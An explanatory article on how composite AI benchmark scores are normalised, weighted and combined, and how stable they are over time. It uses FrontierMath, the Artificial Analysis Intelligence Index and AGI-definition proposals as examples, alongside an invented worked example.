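# Composite and trimmed benchmark scores as measures of AI progress, and how stable they are over time

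## What a composite capability score is and why people use one

A composite capability score is a single number that summarizes how an artificial intelligence (AI) model performed on several benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. It might be a few dozen mathematics problems or several thousand multiple-choice questions, scored by the percentage of correct answers. The benchmarks in a composite are called its suite. People cite composites to show which model is currently best and to judge how fast AI is improving. Judging progress is much harder, because benchmarks that separated models a few years ago often no longer do.

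### How a benchmark score arises

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025 with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python code on each problem, and must submit a short program that returns its answer. It can use at most one million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per problem, and must submit once it reaches 660,000. The score is the share of problems the model answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

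A test harness is the software that gives a model the problems and tools, enforces the limits and collects the answers. Its settings can change a score substantially. OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* lists its score as 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changed two settings and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

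A score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Two runs can also get the same score by solving partly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two such runs of GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, which each scored 13% on the 48 problems then in use. Together, the two runs solved eight problems, or 17%.

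Practical problems in running a benchmark can also affect its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records several for the original version of the benchmark. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems when Epoch tested Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch generally had to mark those as wrong. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out, but it reran only a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026 it found faults in two problems and adjusted the scores of models it had tested months before.

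Together, such differences can more than double a score. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI's own test the following April gave a score closer to 10%. OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model and an earlier set of problems. Epoch AI says a stronger harness or more computing time may also have contributed.

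Still, a benchmark score is more informative than a string of announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom argue this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, citing recent news of AI systems solving open mathematical problems. Nobody discloses how many problems the systems tried and failed to solve, so the successes are "a numerator without a denominator". A benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance and reports the results on all of them.

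### Why one benchmark cannot show a long trend

The frontier trend on a benchmark is the best score reached by any released model, tracked over time. On FrontierMath Tier 4, it rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in fourteen months. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), puts the best score at the launch on 11 July 2025 at about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, written five days later, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of 48 problems, and zero for most other leading models. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 19% and, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier AI system had solved, and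 Epoch declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI, as funder, has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, which could give its models an advantage on them. The scores so far don't show one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not.

A more serious problem is that the 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the wider FrontierMath collection. The corrected version followed in June. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, Epoch repaired 12 and removed 7. A model that solved a faulty problem properly could still lose the point, so the original set probably had a practical ceiling well below 100%. The corrections must therefore account for some of the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on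 the old set and the 83.0% that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the new one. Measuring how much would require testing the same models on both versions.

The corrected set is also small. Epoch keeps 41 of its 43 problems private for testing, so each problem is worth 2.4 points, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. The two reported scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 90.2% from 量子位 and 87.8% from OpenAI, differ by the value of one problem.

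Tier 4 scores rose unusually fast, but their rise had the shape typical of benchmarks, which Epoch AI describes as an S-curve. A bad model and a much worse one both score zero, or whatever guessing yields, which is 25% on questions with four options. A very good model and a far better one both score close to 100%. The score responds to ability only between these extremes, and when models improve quickly they don't spend long there. A single benchmark therefore tracks only a short part of a long development, and a slow start or a flattening at the end may reflect only the benchmark's floor or ceiling.

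Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the same idea down for single tasks. In their model, the power of a task to tell models apart is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the difficulty of the task, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and φ is a curve that peaks when the two are equal and falls away on either side. The factor (1 − *z*) lowers the result when the task has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. The difficulty of a task stays put while *c* climbs, so every task has one period of usefulness and then fades. The single peak is an assumption of the model rather than something they measured. It's a natural one, though: a task that every model solves, or that none does, cannot separate them.

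A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turned a definition like this into an index, exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the expected error in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which they label high or very high saturation. That count probably overstates how many benchmarks have top scores near the maximum, because the index also rises when the top models are stuck together at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a benchmark can recover from it.

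The five models with Tier 4 scores in OpenAI's September table range from 73.2% to 97.6%. Putting those scores into the formula gives an index of about 0.18, which counts as low, though the figure is rough because the expected error is large with 41 problems. Epoch's verdict is still reasonable because it concerns the top of the scale, where the next record can add at most 2.4 points, however much better the next model is. Tier 4 can therefore measure little further progress at the frontier, but it can still help rank the models behind the leader.

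Its successor, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on it with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Anyone who wants to plot a single trend line from 2025 through 2027 needs a way to combine scores from the two benchmarks.

### Combining several benchmarks

Benchmarks can be combined into a longer-running measure because they saturate at different times. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collects the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks between February 2019 and December 2025, and the best scores pass 90% at different dates on different benchmarks. When the best models are near the maximum score on one benchmark, another still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and a third is still too hard for nearly all of them. A composite of all the benchmarks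 can therefore keep rising long after scores on any one of them have levelled off.

People also use composite scores because they cover a broader range of tasks than a single benchmark. In OpenAI's own table, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1, its closest rival from Anthropic, by almost ten points on Tier 4, but loses by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a wide-ranging set of expert questions. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the benchmark. Averaging over many benchmarks makes the choice of any one matter less, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

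There are four broad ways of doing the combining:

- A weighted average gives each benchmark a fixed share of the total, as the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis does.
- A trimmed average drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and takes the mean of what is left.
- An average with exclusions leaves out particular benchmarks or tasks by name, usually because someone has judged them noisy, broken or saturated.
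- A latent-variable index comes from a statistical model that assigns an ability to every AI system and a difficulty to every benchmark, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Which of them is best depends on what the number is for. Someone choosing a model to use today needs only a ranking, so equal gaps in score don't have to mean equal gaps in capability. The candidates can all take the same versions of the same tests, and a test that is too easy or a clumsy harness often affects them all in much the same way.

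Measuring change over years requires much more than ranking models does. The size of each step matters as well as its direction. The models may be years apart, and few benchmarks are informative about both the older and the newer ones. Often the scores don't exist. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Strong models already score close to the maximum on both. Developers can have other reasons for leaving a result out, such as cost or marketing, but the old series of scores ends either way. What follows concerns measuring change, and discusses rankings only where they bear on it.

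### An invented example

The differences between the methods are easiest to see in a small example with invented numbers. Three models, released a year apart, are tested on the same eight benchmarks under identical conditions. The scores below are percentages and have no measurement error.

| Benchmark | Early model | Middle model | Late model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 95 | 96 |
| B | 85 | 92 | 95 |
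| C | 70 | 84 | 91 |
| D | 55 | 70 | 82 |
| E | 40 | 58 | 72 |
| F | 20 | 35 | 52 |
| G | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| H | 1 | 2 | 15 |

The models are easy to rank, since the Late model scores highest on every benchmark and the Early model scores lowest. The pace of improvement is harder to judge because it varies by benchmark. On benchmarks A to E, the models gained less in the second year than in the first. On F, G and H they gained more, and on G the gain rose from 5 points in the first year to 30 in the second. Scores on A had little room to rise from the start, and scores on H barely changed in the first year.

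How much progress, then, did each year bring, and was the second year faster than the first?

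## How scores are normalised, weighted and combined

The designer of a composite has to choose how to put the scores on a common scale, how much each benchmark counts, and which formula combines the results into one number. With the 24 invented scores, different reasonable choices make progress in the second year appear anywhere from exactly as fast as in the first to more than twice as fast.

### Putting scores on a common scale

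Normalisation means converting scores with different units or ranges to a common scale before combining them. Even percentages may need it, because guessing lifts the bottom of the scale on multiple-choice tests but hardly at all on tests with open answers. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate *g* from the score *s* and stretches the remainder over the full scale:

corrected score = 100 × (*s* − *g*) / (100 − *g*)

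*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports scores of 25.2% for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model and 77.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Correcting for guessing changes these scores to 0.3 and 70.4. On a four-option test, the correction widens every gap between models by a third, which also gives the test a third more influence on an average. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge exam with ten options per question, the gaps would grow by only a ninth.

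A second method, min-max scaling, uses the lowest and highest scores on a benchmark as the ends of the scale:

scaled score = (*s* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Shanghai AI Lab sets both ends of each benchmark's scale from the models it tested, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. It does this because benchmarks spread models out very differently. Scores ran from 72.0% to 98.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 6.7% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. In a plain average of the raw scores, the gap between the best and worst models on AIME would count about three times as much as the gap on HumanEval.

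The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the table. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 83.5% on HumanEval, which becomes 0.44 after scaling. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest score in the table. Without it, the lowest score would be 78.7% and Mistral Small's scaled score would drop to 0.25, although its answers would be the same. This matters little for ranking one batch of models, but in a long series every new record lowers the scaled scores of all the older models.

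In the invented example, min-max scaling gives the Early model 0 and the Late model 100 on every benchmark. A gain of 4 points on benchmark A now counts as much as a gain of 35 points on G, because each is the full gap between the worst and best models. The Middle model averages 49.0, so the gains of the two years are almost equal, at 49.0 and 51.0.

Fixed anchors keep a system's score from depending on the other models being scored. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses the same formula but sets both ends of the range in advance and keeps them fixed for as long as a leaderboard runs. Results below the range become 0 and results above it become 1. Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language model as the lower anchor and a team of experts as the upper one, so any two systems that perform worse than the language model both score 0, even if one is better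 than the other.

Some benchmarks have graders compare two models' answers to the same task and pick the better one, instead of scoring each model as a percentage. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns these wins and losses into ratings. Only the differences between ratings matter. In the standard formula, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead to winning 91%. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so anyone averaging them with percentages has to choose which rating counts as 0 and which as 100.

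### Combining the scores

The next step is to give each benchmark a weight. Let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the weights, adding up to 1, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the scores. The weighted arithmetic mean is

*C* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

With equal weights of one eighth, the three invented models score 46.0, 55.8 and 67.9. Scores rose by 9.8 points in the first year and 12.1 in the second, so progress sped up by about a quarter. Under this formula, a point counts equally on every benchmark, and a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another.

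The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

*C* = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ

The same three models now score 24.3, 34.7 and 59.3. The score rises by 10.4 points in the first year and 24.6 in the second, more than twice as much.

The difference comes from the hardest benchmarks. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the scores and converts the result back, so equal ratios count equally. A rise from 1% to 2% on benchmark H therefore counts as much as a rise from 5% to 10% on G. In the first year, H's one-point rise accounted for 1% of the increase in the arithmetic mean but 24% of the increase in the logarithm of the geometric mean. In the second year, G and H together accounted for 44% of the arithmetic increase and 79% of the logarithmic one.

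Chojecki, who builds his index on this formula, gives the general rule. The effect of a small improvement on one benchmark is

∂*C*/∂*s* = (*w*/*s*) × *C*

so it is largest where the score is lowest. If the Middle model gained one more point on H, its geometric mean would rise by 1.8. One more point on A would add less than 0.05. The arithmetic mean would rise by 0.125 in both cases.

This property may appeal to people who think the first successes on a very hard benchmark matter most, but scores of 1% or 2% are also the least certain in relative terms. On a benchmark with 100 problems, the difference between them is one problem.

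A score of zero on any benchmark makes the geometric mean zero. Designers usually replace zeros with a small positive number, called a floor, but the result then depends heavily on the number they pick. Suppose the Early model had scored 0% on H instead of 1%. With a floor of 0.1%, its geometric mean would be 18.2, and with a floor of 0.0001% it would be 7.7. With the lower floor, the first year would show a gain of 27.0 points and progress would look faster than in the second year, reversing the original finding.

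The mean win rate drops the size of the gaps altogether. For each benchmark, it counts the share of the other models that a given model beats, and then averages those shares:

*C* = average over benchmarks of (models beaten / other models tested)

Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large suite launched in 2022, made this method well known. It uses only the order of the models on each benchmark, so it needs no normalisation and can combine percentages with Elo ratings. In the invented example, the Late model beats both others on every benchmark and the Middle model always beats the Early one, so the Late, Middle and Early models have win rates of 100%, 50% and 0%. These rates would be the same if the Late model led by only a fraction of a point on each benchmark. Adding a fourth, stronger model would cut the Late model's rate to 67%. Win rates therefore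 rank a given set of models without measuring how much models have improved over time.

| Method | Early | Middle | Late | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 46.0 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Arithmetic mean after min-max scaling | 0 | 49.0 | 100 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Geometric mean | 24.3 | 34.7 | 59.3 | 10.4 | 24.6 |
| Mean win rate | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

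The gains in different rows are in different units, so they can be compared only within a row. Unlike a trimmed mean, these methods keep all the scores.

### Nominal and effective weight

A benchmark's nominal weight is the share the formula assigns to it. Its effective weight is the share it contributes to the differences between models' composite scores. For two models and an arithmetic mean, the effective weight is the gap between their benchmark scores, multiplied by the nominal weight and divided by the gap between their composite scores.

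Benchmark A in the invented example has a nominal weight of 12.5% but accounts for only 2.3% of the difference between the Early and Late models, because its score changed by 4 points over the two years while the eight benchmarks together changed by 175. A benchmark on which all models score the same would contribute nothing to that difference, and raising its nominal weight would only reduce the influence of the others.

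Effective weights also shift over time, even when the nominal weights are fixed. G accounted for 6% of the composite's gain in the first year and 31% in the second. A composite with fixed weights therefore mainly measures progress on the benchmarks that are in the steep middle part of their S-curves at the time, and these may change considerably over the years.

Equally weighted benchmarks also have unequal influence in real scores. In a plain average of the 11 general benchmarks in Shanghai AI Lab's table, each has a nominal weight of 9%. But AIME accounts for 16% of the 45-point average gap between o4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, while IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, accounts for less than 4%. AIME has the most influence on this comparison, but it is also the most exposed to luck because it has only 30 problems, the fewest of the 11.

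Min-max scaling evens out the ranges, but it does nothing about overlap. Benchmarks that measure much the same ability rise and fall together, and their effects add up. With more than two models, the effective weight of a benchmark is

*e* = *w* × Cov(*s*, *C*) / Var(*C*)

where Var(*C*) is the variance of the composite across models and Cov(*s*, *C*) is the extent to which the benchmark score varies along with it. Consider a suite of two coding tests on which models get identical scores, plus an unrelated memory test with the same spread. The nominal weights are one third each. The formula gives each coding test an effective weight of 40% and the memory test 20%. Coding counts double in the average, and produces four fifths of the variance.

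Shanghai AI Lab weights its general benchmarks equally for balance. However, three of them are coding tests, and a fourth, classed as "agentic", consists of programming-competition problems. Programming therefore gets 36% of the weight in the general score, while knowledge and instruction following get 9% each. A designer can limit this imbalance by weighting categories first and then dividing each category's weight among its benchmarks, as long as the categories measure different things.

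### Inside the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a prominent average weighted by category. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 (November 2026), which groups nine benchmarks into four categories weighted at 25% each.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects with many source files | 91 | 15% |
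| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers drawn from long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
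| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and avoidance of made-up answers | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions with open answers | 1,000 | 10% |

None of the nine is a multiple-choice test, so there is no guessing rate to subtract. Eight of them yield shares between 0 and 100%, which can go straight into the average. The exception is AA-Briefcase, where judge models compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis merges those results with the share of fixed criteria that each submission meets, and expresses the whole as an Elo rating. The conversion rule is

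component = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. A rating of 500 or less earns nothing, and 2500 or more earns full marks. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting serves as the reference point of the rating scale, with a rating of 1000. Its component is therefore 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to its index.

A model that gains 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase raises its score on that component by 100/2000, or 0.05. At a weight of 15%, this adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points to its index. A gain of five percentage points on FrontierCode, which has the same nominal weight, has the same effect. The two gains are equivalent only because of the divisor of 2000. With a divisor of 1000, the same 100 Elo points would add 1.5 index points. The divisor also affects the component's effective weight. If the models under comparison had ratings between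 800 and 1600, AA-Briefcase could separate them by at most 6 index points, out of a nominal 15.

Elo ratings shift as new models join the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, which keeps old index scores from drifting. As a result, the official total can differ from one computed with the ratings now on the website, as Raschka (2026) points out. He computes category scores from the published results. For Mistral Large 4 under version 5.0, which had the same weights, these are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. Their average is 26.05 and the official total was 26.0, a negligible difference here.

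When each benchmark's weight is divided by its number of tasks, one CritPt problem is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond. The categories also overlap in the skills they test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts towards coding and Terminal-Bench-Science towards science, but both require the model to work in a command-line terminal. The two benchmarks together make up a quarter of the index. A developer who improved only a model's terminal use would probably raise its scores in both categories.

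AA-Omniscience enters the index as two parts, with a 10% weight on correct answers and a 5% weight on the absence of made-up ones. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points, because it would make nothing up. Zero on the index therefore doesn't quite mean zero ability, and the lowest scores are hard to interpret.

The index is an arithmetic mean, so strong results on some benchmarks can offset weak results on others. Several of its benchmarks are far stricter within a single task. On GDP.pdf, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. A task scores zero on FrontierCode if the solution fails a single blocking check, and on AutomationBench if the model violates a guardrail. A model that finishes nine steps of an office workflow and then emails the wrong client gets nothing for that task, but it can make up the loss on physics problems. The main dispute about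 weights and formulas is whether a composite should allow such trade-offs between abilities.

### The dispute over equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, and gives each domain 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

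| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth". Each domain can contribute at most 10% of the total, which limits how much developers can raise the score by improving in areas where they already do well, such as mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable and that a simple sum can mislead. A system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage, they say, would suffer from a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside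 the total.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights are not neutral. They amount to a strong claim that all the domains matter equally, and research on human intelligence suggests that they don't. A slow system can still learn and reason, he argues, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He would weight domains by their centrality, using the formula

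*w* = λ*g* + (1 − λ)*u*

Here *g* reflects how strongly a domain correlates with general intelligence in human test results, and *u* is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on that domain. Each adds up to 1 across the ten domains. The constant λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and Reynolds wants evaluators to report how the total changes as λ varies. His example weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

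Those example weights give long-term memory storage 7%, down from 10% under equal weights, so a system without any memory loses less. Applied to the domain scores in the table, they raise GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to 30%. The scheme weakens the penalty that Reynolds's main example seems to call for because the weights rely on statistics about people, and Reynolds admits that such correlations are a stand-in for experiments nobody can run on humans. Patterns from human tests also may not carry over to AI systems, since abilities go together in people, whereas GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

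Reynolds advises laboratories to report totals with both equal weights and his own, and treats a close match as a sign that equal weights did no harm. The two totals show fairly similar progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with a rise of 30 points using equal weights and 34 using his. A latent-variable index instead uses a statistical model to infer how much each benchmark should count.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, leaves the weights alone and attacks the addition. An arithmetic mean assumes that excellence in one domain can compensate for failure in another. In his view general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because a system is limited by its weakest essential part. Hendrycks and colleagues say something similar themselves when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst components. Fourati therefore uses a family of means with an adjustable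 exponent *p*:

*C*ₚ = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The generalised mean is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak domains even more, and as *p* approaches minus infinity only the weakest domain counts. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% with the arithmetic mean (one point above its current total), 16% with the geometric mean and zero with the harmonic mean. He calls the strictest versions "excessively punitive" and proposes averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

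The drop comes almost entirely from GPT-5's zero on memory storage, not from its unevenness across the other domains. Without memory storage, the geometric mean of the other nine domains is 58%, close to their arithmetic mean of 63%. With memory storage included, the geometric mean depends on the floor used in place of zero. It is 15% with a floor of one millionth of the full scale, which roughly reproduces Fourati's figure, 31% with a floor of 0.1%, and 39% with a floor of 1%, although no memory test could distinguish between these floors.

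The averaged score has a similar weakness, because it depends on how far down the range of *p* extends. GPT-5 gets practically zero for every *p* below −0.5, so starting at −2 instead of −1 would lower its score from 24% to about 16%. Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage on a hard benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and an easier set would have produced scores closer to 58%.

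Strict formulas are also sensitive to how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five skills, including full marks for deduction and zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati's recalculation with a geometric mean lowers the score to 19% with the skills' original weights, or 5.5% with equal weights. He reads this as a sign that the domain scores are inflated. It also means that a designer can lower a score just by splitting a domain until one part scores zero.

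Chojecki's index for autonomous AI has the same problem at its lowest levels. The index is a weighted geometric mean of ten properties, one of which is a system's ability to improve itself without human help. Chojecki defines the first two levels, fixed automation and simple language-model agents, as having none of this ability, so every system on either level scores exactly zero. The index therefore doesn't change between the two levels, although the step is large in practice.

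Penalising a weak domain makes sense for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent, since a system that forgets everything arguably isn't, but it works much less well for measuring progress. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in memory storage, which rises from 0% to 30%. With the domain scores in the table, that improvement raises the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean, with the floor at one millionth, from 15% to 54%.

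## What it means for a score to be stable

By a plain average of the invented scores, progress was about a quarter faster in the second year than in the first. Whether to trust a finding like that depends on how stable the composite is, but people use "stable" to mean at least four different properties.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same model gets the same score when someone measures it again | Run the suite several times under identical settings |
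| Robustness | The trend survives the loss of any one benchmark or model | Drop each in turn and recompute the trend |
| Freedom from revision | Old models keep their scores when the suite changes | Compare the published scores of the same models before and after the change |
| Predictive stability | A trend fitted to early data predicts later data | Fit the trend to the scores as they stood at an earlier date, then compare it with what followed |

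A score can have any one of these and lack another.

### Measuring the same model twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run of a benchmark rarely gives exactly the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that a model has to fix by reading and editing code over many steps. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One combination, which used the mid-sized open model Qwen3-32B, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

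Setting the temperature to zero didn't make runs repeatable, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still caused small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

A gain of two or three points in a single run may be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain about 36. The noise in an average score falls with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs.

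Repeatability also depends on how the answers are marked. On LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use, an AI judge writes new marking criteria for every run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 23 runs of one configuration scored between 57.9% and 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of operating particle-physics software, uses a fixed scoring program. The standard deviation of its scores over five runs averaged 1.3 points, and 82.5% of the pass-or-fail outcomes never changed. The two tests differ in other ways, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

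### Dropping, revising and predicting

The invented scores have no measurement error, so they are perfectly repeatable. Their trend still isn't robust, because whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on including benchmark G, one of the eight. Without G, the average gains 8% less in the second year than in the first. Dropping any other single benchmark leaves the second-year gain 9% to 41% larger than the first, with the highest figure coming from dropping C.

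The ECI is open to revision by design. Epoch AI fits the scores of all models together, so a new model or benchmark can slightly shift the scores of older models whose own results haven't changed. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores don't shift, though Epoch says it may revisit them.

Some revisions change a score in order to correct a known error, which makes the score less stable but more accurate. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, and rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable one counts as 100%. This raises GPT-5.4 Pro's old score from 38% to about 63%.

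Freezing existing scores also does not make later ones easier to predict. Even if the results on benchmark G could never change, a straight line through the Early model's 5% and the Middle model's 10% would have predicted 15% for the Late model, which scored 40%. Conversely, a correction that raised every composite score by two points would revise all of them but leave forecasts of the yearly gains unchanged.

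The choice of formula also affects predictive stability. A straight line through the first two models' arithmetic means predicts 65.5 for the Late model. The actual value is 67.9, so the forecast falls short by a fifth of the second year's gain. The same method with geometric means predicts 45.1 when the actual value is 59.3, a shortfall of more than half the gain.

A fair test of a forecast has to use the scores that a forecaster would have seen at the time. Min-max scaling appears to do best, with a prediction of 98 against an actual 100, but its scale uses the Late model's results as its upper end, and nobody had those results when the Middle model came out. At that point the Early model would have scored 0 and the Middle model 100, and extending the straight line would have given a prediction of 200.

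### Why more benchmarks remove less noise than expected

Averaging reduces noise because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel out. How far they cancel depends on whether they are correlated. For a weighted average, the variance of the error is

Var(*C*) = Σ *w*ᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error on benchmark *i*, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors on benchmarks *i* and *j*, and the second sum runs over every pair of benchmarks. If all *n* benchmarks have the same weight, the same σ and the same ρ, this simplifies to

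Var(*C*) = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding benchmarks shrinks only the part divided by *n*. However many there are, the variance never drops below ρσ². With an error of 2 points on each benchmark, the composite has the following standard deviation:

| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
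| 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

If the noise in different benchmarks has a correlation of 0.2, averaging sixteen of them reduces noise only as much as averaging four independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, going from eight benchmarks to sixteen removes 0.04 points of noise. The row for eight benchmarks also applies to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because the squares of its nine unequal weights add up to exactly one eighth, the same as for eight equal weights.

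A composite averages out errors less well when they are correlated across benchmarks. This happens when one cause affects many benchmarks at once, such as a shared harness that cuts off long answers or a judge model that favours a certain style. The luck of a single run is mostly independent from one benchmark to the next, so a composite averages it out well. Scores may also rise together over the years simply because models improve, but that does not stop the composite from averaging out errors.

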